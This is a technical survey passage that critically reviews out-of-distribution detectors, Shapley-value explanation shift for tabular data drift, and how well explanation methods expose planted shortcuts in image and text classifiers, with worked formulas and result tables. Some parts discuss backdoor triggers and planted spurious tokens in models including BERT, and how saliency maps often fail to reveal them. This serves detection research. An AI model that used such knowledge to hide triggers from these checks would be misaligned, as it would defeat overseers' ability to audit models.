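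The method also needs a lot of computation. In related experiments it took about 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor with 2,000 changes to the weights, though 250 changes worked nearly as well and would take about an eighth of the time. Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed it mainly to catch backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and it did much better at that. They suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. Because it doesn't compare activations, it might catch inputs that other detectors miss, but they leave testing such combinations to future work.

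### Explaining the alarm

The main remaining argument for counterfactual distance on CIFAR-10 is that it also gives a useful reason for its alarms, which would make it better than an equally accurate detector that doesn't. Stoica and colleagues illustrate this advantage with a network trained on the digits 0 to 5, which classified an 8 as a 3. Their system displays the training images closest to the input, both from the predicted class and from the others. The nearest 3s looked quite different from the 8, and the nearest 2s were closer in the embedding but didn't match it well either, which suggests that the input belongs to a new class. In a second case, the network classified an oddly written 5 as a 0. The nearest images from other classes were 5s that clearly resembled the input, which suggests that it is an unusual member of a known class.

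That distinction could be useful, since an operator might discard the input in the first case and correct the label in the second. But the display only requires a search for the nearest training images in each class, so it would work equally well with a nearest-neighbour detector, or any other, and is not a reason to prefer the counterfactual score. Anyone who looks at the 8 and knows that the network was trained on 0 to 5 can also see what is wrong without the display.

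Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, separate the explanation from the detector altogether. Their method learns a set of concepts from the classifier's internal activity, then rebuilds that activity from the concepts alone and runs an existing detector on the result. If the detector works as well as before, the concepts hold most of the information it needs. They call this detection completeness:

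completeness = (AUROC with concepts − 0.5) / (AUROC of the original − 0.5)

If the original AUROC is 0.90 and the AUROC with concepts is 0.88, completeness is 0.38/0.40 = 0.95.

One study tested five detectors, including softmax probability, energy and the Mahalanobis score, with a classifier of 50 kinds of animal. Concepts learned only to explain the classifier preserved at least 97% of its accuracy above chance, but their detection completeness was only 0.67 to 0.77 on photographs of places. Concepts learned to explain the detector as well reached 0.94 to 0.97. An explanation of why a classifier labels an image "collie" may therefore leave out much of what a detector uses to reject that image.

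To explain a decision, the method compares an image's concept scores with the average for accepted images of the same predicted class. For the energy detector and the class "collie", two important concepts looked like furry dog skin and an oval dog face. The detector accepted one image from the places collection because it scored high for dog fur, which the picture did contain. Choi and colleagues consider this an understandable mistake. The detector also rejected a familiar horse that the classifier had called a collie. The horse scored unusually on the concepts for "horse" too, which included a round brown body, so the researchers suggest adding black and white horses to the training data.

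This second example is more useful than the display of digits, because it points to a repair that isn't obvious from the picture, though Choi and colleagues did not test it. For "dolphin", one of the main concepts was the wavy surface of the sea. They take this as a sign that the detector agrees with human intuition, but it could equally mean that the detector would reject a dolphin in an indoor pool.

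The method also needs a separate collection of unfamiliar images to learn from. High completeness doesn't mean that people understand the concepts, and Choi and colleagues ran no study with users. They argue that such a study would be harder to design for a detector than for a classifier, because people can guess which features identify a dolphin but have no clear idea of what the whole range of familiar images looks like. Stoica and colleagues also leave user studies to future work.

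A suitable trial would give two groups the same flagged inputs and predictions, show the explanation to only one group, and ask both to decide whether to accept the prediction, correct it or discard the input. The group without explanations would probably do very well with digits and animals. Explanations are more likely to help with inputs that are hard to judge by eye, such as X-rays from a new machine.

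### Whether these detectors measure unfamiliarity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a simple example of a detector failing. When the Mahalanobis score was used to detect images of dogs given to a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The classifier was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped.

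A better measure of distance can't fully solve this problem. In tests on ImageNet, even a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar images and the harder unfamiliar ones could not cleanly separate the two groups by their features. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most informative directions raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. The directions that worked best for one collection of these images made detection worse on others.

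This criticism applies fully to counterfactual distance, which depends only on the embedding. A dog and a cat with the same embedding get the same score, whichever method finds the counterfactual. Like softmax probability, counterfactual distance also reflects uncertainty about the label, which is different from unfamiliarity. A familiar picture that could be either a cat or a dog lies near the boundary and may be flagged, while an airplane with strongly cat-like features may not be. The third image in the two-number example goes unflagged for the same reason.

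VeriX+ works with pixels instead of the embedding, but it measures how easily the predicted class could change, so it too measures uncertainty about the label. Its large explanations for misclassified digits are what we would expect if the criticism is right.

Functional attribution may partly avoid this problem because it changes weights throughout the network. The network's outputs for two images with the same embedding can respond differently to these changes if the earlier layers detected different features in each image. But if the network recognises a dog by the same ears and fur as a cat, its outputs for the two would still respond similarly. The method's weak results on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data suggest that this happens often. Running the method on the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks would directly test whether it avoids the problem.

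All three can be defended on the grounds that a detector should find any input the model can't handle, wherever it comes from. By that standard, VeriX+ correctly flags a badly written digit. But a classifier that confidently labels a dog as a cat can't handle the dog either, and a detector that relies on the same overlapping features will miss it.

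## Detecting a change in tabular data from Shapley values

A new batch of data can differ from earlier data even if every row looks ordinary. Suppose most of a bank's loan applicants were in their thirties last year and most are in their sixties this year. A detector that judges one applicant at a time may flag nobody, because no single applicant is unusual, but the bank's model now works on a different population. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) proposed detecting such changes from a model's Shapley values, and Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) published a fuller version under the same title. The method needs no labels for the new data, which is useful because a bank may wait years to learn who repaid.

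### Shapley values for one prediction

The attributions in the factory example were Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the expected output over every order of revealing the features. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let v(T) be the expected output when only the features in the set T are known. With p features in total, N being the set of all of them, feature j gets

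φ_j = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{j}} [ |T|! · (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in T come before feature j. The second is what j adds once the features in T are known.

Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₁x₂, the features are independent and each averages zero, and the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2. If we know neither feature, the expected output is 0. If we know only x₁, it is 1, because the product averages zero. It is 0 if we know only x₂, and the output is 3 if we know both.

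| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ first | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

The two values add up to 3, the whole difference from the average output. A feature that never affects the output gets zero. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the SHAP method on these values and showed that only one attribution in a broad class of additive attributions has a set of desirable properties. With 20 features there are about a million sets T, so practical versions use approximations or shortcuts. TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, is fast enough to explain a large table.

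### Telling old explanations from new ones

Mougan and colleagues train a model, f, on the old data. They then compute Shapley values for the new rows and for old rows that f did not train on. They label the old explanations 0 and the new ones 1, and train a second classifier, g, to tell them apart. If g has an AUC of about 0.5 on rows it did not train on, the explanations look alike. A higher AUC means a larger shift, and g's coefficients show which features' attributions moved.

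The AUC is a better measure of the size of a change than a p-value. If an attribution's average moves by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a test with 50,000 rows on each side will almost certainly detect the change, but the AUC will be only about 0.51.

Three small cases show when testing the Shapley values differs from testing the inputs or the predictions. In the old data, x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance one. The old data is also the reference for the attributions.

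| Model | Change in the new data | Each input separately | Predictions | Average attributions (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | Mean of x₂ rises to 1 | x₂ changes | Unchanged | (0, 0), unchanged |
| x₁ + x₂ | Means move to +1 and −1 | Both change | Unchanged | (0, 0) to (1, −1) |
| x₁ · x₂ | Correlation rises to 0.8 | Unchanged | Mean rises to 0.8 | (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.4) |

In the first case the attributions are 3x₁ and 0, however x₂ changes. A test of the inputs detects a change in x₂, even though the model ignores that column. A test of the explanations does not, but neither does a test of the predictions, and the input test would not either if the unused column were dropped from it.

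In the second case the two movements cancel in the predictions, which have mean 0 and variance 2 before and after the change. The attributions are equal to x₁ and x₂, so the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.84 whether it uses the attributions or the inputs. For any linear model, the attributions contain no information that the inputs lack, because each attribution is an input shifted and multiplied by its weight.

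The third case is the most favourable to explanations. Each feature on its own has the same distribution as before, but x₁ and x₂ now tend to be high or low together. The calculation above gives each feature an attribution of x₁x₂/2. The average of x₁x₂ equals the correlation, 0.8, so each attribution averages 0.4. However, the prediction is x₁x₂, twice either attribution, so monitoring the predictions gives the same information.

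In each of these cases, therefore, one of the two simple tests does at least as well as the attributions. The advantage of the attributions is that a single test on them handles all three cases, while the input test raises a needless alarm in the first and misses the third, and the prediction test misses the second. It is also debatable whether an alarm is useful in the second case, since the model is as accurate as before if the true label is still x₁ + x₂.

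In a fourth case, by contrast, the predictions reveal a change that the attributions can miss. The model is x₁ + x₂, and the correlation between the features again rises to 0.8. The variance of the predictions rises from 2 to 3.6, which a test of their spread would detect. Mougan and colleagues argue that the attributions of a linear model also reveal this change, but their calculation fills in unknown features using the new correlation. With interventional Shapley values, each attribution keeps its old distribution. If g is a logistic regression, it cannot detect the change from these attributions, because it can only use differences in averages here and the averages stay the same.

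### Synthetic and census data

Mougan and colleagues' first experiment resembles the third case. They drew 50,000 rows in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0 and 50,000 in which the correlation was 0.2, and trained boosted decision trees to predict x₁x₂. They compared the two samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the two inputs and below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both attributions. They did not report the same test for the predictions, whose average should have risen from 0 to about 0.2.

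A second experiment did include the predictions. The target was x₁x₂ + x₃, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ rose in steps from 0 to 1. Mougan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on US census records, with a model that predicted income. They trained it only on records of white people, without race as a feature, and mixed a growing share of Black people's records into the new data. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the true size of the change, where 1 is perfect. The Wasserstein distance is how far values must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

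| Measure | Synthetic data | Census, logistic regression | Census, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
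| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

On the census data, a KS test on the inputs detected the shift as well as the explanations did. Mougan and colleagues write that their method detected it better than the best baselines, but they also call the difference between the top two methods statistically insignificant, and the KS test is nominally ahead.

The synthetic result overstates the advantage of the explanation test. The 0.18 for a classifier on the inputs probably comes from using logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation when the averages stay the same. Mougan and colleagues' conceptual summary lists a classifier on the inputs as able to detect this kind of shift, and one that can combine features, such as boosted trees, should do so. The Wasserstein distance between predictions was close behind the explanation test in every column. Explanations do have a modest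 advantage on the synthetic data, because x₃ adds noise to the predictions but gets its own attribution. At a correlation of 0.8, the average prediction moves by about 0.57 of its original standard deviation, while the attributions of x₁ and x₂ move by 0.8 of theirs.

These correlations are also weak evidence of how well a detector would work in practice. A measure that rose linearly from only 0.500 to 0.510 would still have a correlation of 1, and the figures include neither a false-alarm rate nor the number of missed shifts.

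In another test, Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on Californians surveyed in 2014 and applied it to people surveyed in 2018. The explanations changed least for Californians and most for Puerto Ricans, with an AUC of 0.74 when both f and g were linear. Place of birth contributed most to the Puerto Rican result. An input test would also show that Puerto Ricans were born in different places from Californians, but the attributions show that the model's output depends on place of birth, which could help an engineer decide where to look first.

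The AUC is hard to compare across models. For one change in the census data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 depending on the choice of f and g, and the change was barely detectable with decision trees of only one or two levels. This variation is partly intended, since a simple model may not use the features that changed. But the variation due to g reflects only the detector, so a team would need to set a separate alarm threshold for each pair of f and g.

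### Changes in the labels

Suppose wages rise while everyone's education, occupation and working hours stay the same. More people now earn over $50,000, so a model trained on the old wages will underestimate many of their incomes. This is a concept shift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the true label.

A test without new labels cannot detect a pure concept shift. The predictions and attributions are calculated from the inputs and a model with fixed weights. If the distribution of the inputs does not change, neither do the distributions of the predictions and attributions, however wrong the model has become. Changing the explanation method or the classifier g does not help the test detect the shift.

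In 2022, Mougan and colleagues presented a synthetic experiment in which Shapley values revealed a concept shift. The target changed from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂², and the attributions differed although the inputs and predictions looked the same. To find this difference, they trained a second model on the new labels and compared its attributions with those of the first. But anyone with those labels can measure the first model's error directly. With 200 labelled rows, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% will usually be clear.

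The 2022 paper also concluded that explanation shift could be a better indicator of declining performance than tests of the inputs or predictions. By 2025, Mougan and colleagues had stated that their method can't predict a decline in performance. They recommend it instead for finding out how a change in the data affects the model's behaviour, which is a more defensible use.

Other detectors that work without labels also have trouble with harmless changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes Detectron, which looks for a second classifier that agrees with the model on old data but disagrees on new data. In one illustration, the data has shifted but the model still classifies every new point correctly. Detectron raises a false alarm because such a second classifier still exists.

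### Monitoring deployed models

The explanation test is available in skshift, an open-source package from Mougan and colleagues. Some monitoring tools use a cruder version. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, for example, compares how features rank by importance in the old and new data. This measure did poorly in the table above, and in the census experiments it levelled off once the unseen group made up 20% to 40% of the data. The ranking ignores the size of the attributions, so it stays the same if three features' average attributions double from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2.

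Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, independently found this weakness. They trained random forests and boosted trees on datasets about credit, crime and consumer spending, then added noise to the test data or rescaled it. They ranked features by average absolute TreeSHAP value and compared the top features before and after the change. In some cases the ranking stayed stable while the model's performance collapsed and false positives rose for protected groups, but in others the ranking changed.

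Zafar and colleagues' result is evidence against monitoring rankings, but not against the AUC test, which they did not run. It also can't establish that their baseline, a drift detector that works on the inputs, is generally better, because they chose drift that this detector could detect. They recommend combining four checks and auditing the model if any check raises an alarm. If the checks were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the combination would raise a false alarm 19% of the time.

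False alarms also accumulate when a team tests many columns in batch after batch, as *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* emphasises. Monitoring software can correct for the number of columns. For example, DataEval's *Distribution Shift* documentation describes testing each column separately, with an optional Bonferroni correction. The explanation test avoids the problem of testing many columns because it gives one AUC for the whole table, but a daily check at the 5% level would still raise about 18 false alarms a year.

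There is little evidence that explanations lead to better results after an alarm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for supply-chain forecasts, uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose the cause of a drift, and its developers argue that this guides repairs better than forecast errors alone. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) compared an explanation-based detector, Profile Drift Detection, with standard ones on three types of model. The number of alarms varied widely between detectors, but accuracy generally stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 whichever one was used.

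## Planted shortcuts and users who were not told about them

Users can test for a shortcut they suspect without an explanation, by changing the cue and rerunning the model, so explanations are most valuable for shortcuts that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test explanations on both known and unknown shortcuts. They concluded that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, but don't reliably reveal an unknown one. However, some of their measurements are hard to interpret, and their trial with 200 people was more favourable to explanations than this conclusion suggests.

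### The planted signals

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five stages of growth, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images of the pre-puberty class, although a tag has no bearing on a child's age.

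To check that a model had learned to use the signal, they calculated a "spurious score". They took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the marked class, j, then added the signal and ran the model again:

score = P[prediction with signal = j | prediction without signal ≠ j]

If a model labels 100 untagged X-rays as something other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag changes 90 of those labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious (called shortcut models here). Models that scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal counted as normal.

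This score is an excellent detector. It takes two runs of the model per image and requires no explanation method, so it is the natural baseline whenever the user knows the signal and can add it to an image. No explanation method could have beaten it in these experiments, which used it to define the correct answers.

### Saliency maps, concepts and training images

The explanations came from three families. The saliency maps used plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient back through the network but discards negative values at each ReLU.

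The concept method was TCAV. Its user first collects images that show a concept, such as a wrist, and other images that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the network's activations at some layer, and its weights give a direction, v, that stands for the concept. For an image with activations h, the sensitivity of class k's score to the concept is

S = ∇f_k(h) · v

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations towards the concept raises the score for the class. The TCAV score is usually the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested the planted signals and the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and finger joints. Even a meaningless set of images produces some direction, so they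 retrained the linear classifier 100 times and kept only statistically significant concepts.

For the third family, they ranked the training images with influence functions. The influence of training image x_i on test image x_t is

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here ℓ is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the training loss. For a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 4 give −2 × 3/4 = −1.5. The negative sign means that counting the training image slightly more heavily would lower the loss on the test image.

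Influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each network and calculated influences for the linear model instead. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's, so the influence rankings apply to the network only approximately.

### What the maps revealed about a known signal

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays and the tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

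| Measure | First map | Second map | Better if | Plain gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut model, tagged image | Ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut model, untagged image | Normal model, same image | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Normal model, tagged image | Shortcut model, same image | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against ideal | Normal model, tagged image | Ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.61 |

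With plain gradients, the shortcut model's map was moderately similar to the ideal map (0.65), but so was the map from the normal model, which ignores the tag (0.56). In the dog task, the normal model's map was closer to the ideal than the shortcut model's (0.76 against 0.71). Across the four methods and three tasks, the two models' similarity scores never differed by more than 0.21. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag, even for someone looking for it.

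Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal value in every task, but it gave similar maps for models that behaved quite differently. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type barely respond to changes in a network's later layers. Guided backpropagation's maps may simply follow sharp edges in the picture, and a printed tag has many of them.

The maps did worse with the blurred background. The known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks, with 0.21 for plain gradients on hand X-rays. Another appendix table, whose abbreviations seem to refer to the same comparison, gives 0.70 for that case, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Poor results here would not be surprising, since highlights scattered over a background give a viewer no particular reason to think of blur.

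### The cause-for-concern value

The cause-for-concern measure is meant to cover unknown signals, where a developer has only untagged images. It compares the shortcut model's maps of those images with a normal model's. If the maps look alike, the developer gets no warning, so a high value is bad and the 0.37 for plain gradients ought to be encouraging.

Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as showing that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag. Because the false-alarm values were typically higher than the cause-for-concern values, they also conclude that the methods are more likely to raise false alarms than to expose a defective model. The high false-alarm values do count against the methods, but the paper defines the cause-for-concern measure so that low values are in their favour.

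The conclusion may still be right, because maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Two normal models with different random seeds may also have a similarity of only 0.37, in which case that value wouldn't indicate a shortcut. The heart-trace classifiers gave different attributions although only their seeds differed. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each type, so they could have measured the similarity between normal models, but they don't report it as a baseline. A developer also has no normal version of the model for comparison. They would have to notice that a single map looks wrong, and SSIM doesn't measure whether they would.

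Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a further problem when they applied the measures to random heat maps. In a toy task with a planted stripe, the random maps scored 0.965 for a known signal, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal maps. The cause-for-concern values were 0.996 for the random maps and 0.991 for the ideal ones. Anyone who saw only these scores could easily miss that the random maps were useless.

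Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.00023 for two images of random noise, which seems to contradict this. The scale of the maps could explain the difference. One factor of SSIM is

(2σ₁₂ + c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two images, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The covariance of two unrelated noise maps is about zero. If their standard deviation is 0.25, this factor is 0.0009/0.1259, or about 0.007. If it is 0.005, the factor is 0.0009/0.00095, or about 0.95. The same kind of noise can therefore look completely different or nearly identical depending on how someone scales the maps, and SSIM values from different studies are not comparable without that information.

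### Concepts and influential images

TCAV was better than the saliency maps at confirming a known signal. When the tag or the stripe was among the tested concepts, its scores clearly separated shortcut models from normal ones, with no false alarms about the normal models. It did not detect reliance on blur. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the models. One would expect this of a method that tests only the concepts its user chooses, although a non-significant test doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

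Adebayo and colleagues also considered ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name the tag in advance. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and did not work for the stripe or the blur. They count this as a failure, but ACE may still help people find the tag, because someone who looked through the segments from 40 tagged images would see it about ten times.

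Influence functions also worked if the user started from a tagged test image, because more of the top-ranked training images had tags when the model relied on the tag. But the share of top-ranked images from the test image's true class, a standard quality check for these rankings, also rose for the shortcut models, so a developer who used that check would have become more confident in the worse model. The share rose because the tag appears in only one class, so a model that matches images by their tags also matches them by class.

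### Recognising shortcut models with a trained classifier

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Explainer Divergence Score. They replace the human user with a classifier that is given one explanation and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used in its training, so 50% means it did no better than guessing. They also show that a perfect classifier's loss would measure the distance between the two sets of explanations in bits. Their classifiers usually fell short of this, so they report accuracy instead.

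For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models. They then trained the classifier on 70 of each and tested it on the other 30 of each. The models recognised simple computer-drawn shapes, either two-dimensional (the dSprites collection) or three-dimensional (3dshapes). The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

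| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Influential training images | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Concepts | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

Every combination did better than guessing. On 3dshapes, the classifier identified shortcut models almost perfectly from their heat maps, even when the image contained no signal and belonged to a class that had never had one. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts that people often can't see.

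The first part of this is overstated. The shortcut was unknown only to an imagined human user. The classifier had learned from explanations of 70 models that relied on the same signal. A developer who could produce those models could also paste the signal onto an image and measure the spurious score. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would have come closer to testing whether it can detect an unknown shortcut.

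It is also unclear what the classifier recognised. Cardozo and colleagues constructed artificial "ideal" heat maps, which always highlight the stripe when the shortcut model uses it. For images without the stripe from unrelated classes, the ideal maps of both models highlight only the shape, so the classifier could do no better than guess (49.2%). With real heat maps from 3dshapes, it scored 99.7% on the same type of image. Training on altered images must therefore have changed the maps in some way unrelated to highlighting the stripe. A classifier given only the models' output probabilities might also have told the models apart, but the main experiments did not include one.

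### The trial with 200 people

To test how people use explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers warned a random half about possible spurious signals and gave the other half, the blinded condition, no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions.

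The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2. Because no group rejected it without a warning, Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

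However, explanations did change the ratings of people who had no warning. People who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4. With any of the three explanations, the median for the shortcut model was 3, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* marks all three conditions as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median for the normal model was still 4, so these participants rated the better model a point higher. This comparison is more informative than the fall in trust in the husky trial, which had no good classifier for comparison. Influential images seem to have made people more sceptical of both models, which wouldn't help anyone to choose between them.

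The difference between a 3 and a 2 matters when a developer has one model and must decide whether to deploy it, because a lukewarm rating might not stop the deployment. A developer choosing between two models only needs the worse one to get a lower rating. The trial therefore gives modest support for using explanations to choose between models, even though no explanation led blinded users to reject a model outright.

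Medians on a five-point scale are a crude summary, and a one-point difference could reflect a small shift in opinion. The significance tests compared means, so the paper can mark some conditions as significant even though their medians equal the control group's. A warning alone didn't help either. Warned participants without explanations gave the shortcut model a higher median rating than the normal one, presumably because predictions alone don't reveal a tag's effect. Letting these participants add a tag to a few photographs and rerun the model would have been a fairer baseline. TCAV's advantage among warned users might well disappear then, since TCAV needs someone to name the tag as a concept first.

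### Cues that are missing from the image

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut will see only images without it, which is often too pessimistic. If the tag appears on 20% of the validation images, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged image 89% of the time, though this falls to about 10% if only 1% of the images have the tag. A developer who sees the map for a tagged image may notice the tag without having suspected it, as people did with "Posting" in the newsgroup trial.

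A saliency map is much less useful when the cue is missing from the image. Suppose a model's score for "sheep" is s + 2p, where s measures how much the animal looks like a sheep and p is 1 if a red patch is present and 0 if not. For a sheep without the patch, multiplying each feature by its weight gives the patch 2 × 0 = 0, so the whole score goes to the animal. If the method instead uses the training average as its reference, and half of the training images had the patch, the patch gets 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1. That would be a valuable clue in a table with a column called "patch", but in a photograph the −1 would fall on an ordinary corner of grass. At best, the map can mark where the cue would have been, without showing what it was.

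Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore look for the cue in the training images. Their method first finds the training images that most affected a prediction, then draws a saliency map over each of them. For the first step it compares the directions in which the two images would change the weights:

S(x_train, x_test) = cos(∇ℓ(x_train), ∇ℓ(x_test))

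If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. A negative cosine means that the training image pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The second step takes the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels to show which pixels matter most to the link between the two images. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but these often picked out unusual images that were hard to interpret.

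They tested this on a classifier of sheep and cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The classifier then often mistook ordinary sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, because the image contained no red square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the new maps highlighted the square.

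The example shows that the method can recover a cue that was absent from the test image. But the list of influential images might have been enough without the maps, since anyone looking at several sheep with identical red squares would notice the squares. Anyone who browsed the sheep in the training data would notice them too. The maps would be more useful for a cue that doesn't stand out, but Bacha and George did not test such a cue or run a trial with users.

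The test images also lacked the square, so the fall in accuracy had already shown that something was wrong. Developers can't count on such a warning, because validation and test data often share the oddities of the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that performance can then drop sharply after deployment, especially for minority groups. If the validation data includes even a few sheep without the square, a developer may find the problem by examining the model's mistakes on sheep.

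In a more systematic check, Bacha and George trained small networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks more often misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels in the influential training images fell inside the patch. But these test images contained the patch, so this part of the evidence concerns a known shortcut. In a separate test of whether the maps mark pixels that matter, a single training step on only the top 10% of an image's pixels reduced the loss on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%.

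An explanation of the whole model can also avoid the need to choose the right image. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray classifier that provides a summary picture for each diagnosis. When the classifier was trained on data in which X-rays with an enlarged heart carried the text "CXR-ROOM1", the summary for that diagnosis clearly showed the text. The text was also faintly visible in the summary for edema, a build-up of fluid that often accompanies an enlarged heart. Users could see the text in these summaries without already knowing about it. But this only works for models built to produce such summaries, and a cue that moves around the image would probably be fainter in them than text in a fixed position.

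### Planted words in text

Saliency methods have done better with planted words, at least when the user picks the right method. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to film reviews and to Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest shortcut, one token indicated the label. In the second type, the token indicated the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The examples containing these shortcuts made each training set 20% larger.

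Bastings and colleagues checked that the models had learned the shortcuts, much as the spurious score does for images. Models trained on data with the planted tokens were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where only those tokens determined the label, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. They then measured precision, the share of the one or two highest-ranked tokens that were planted. The table shows the average precision over the nine combinations of three datasets and three shortcuts, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of language network.

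| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, best settings | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

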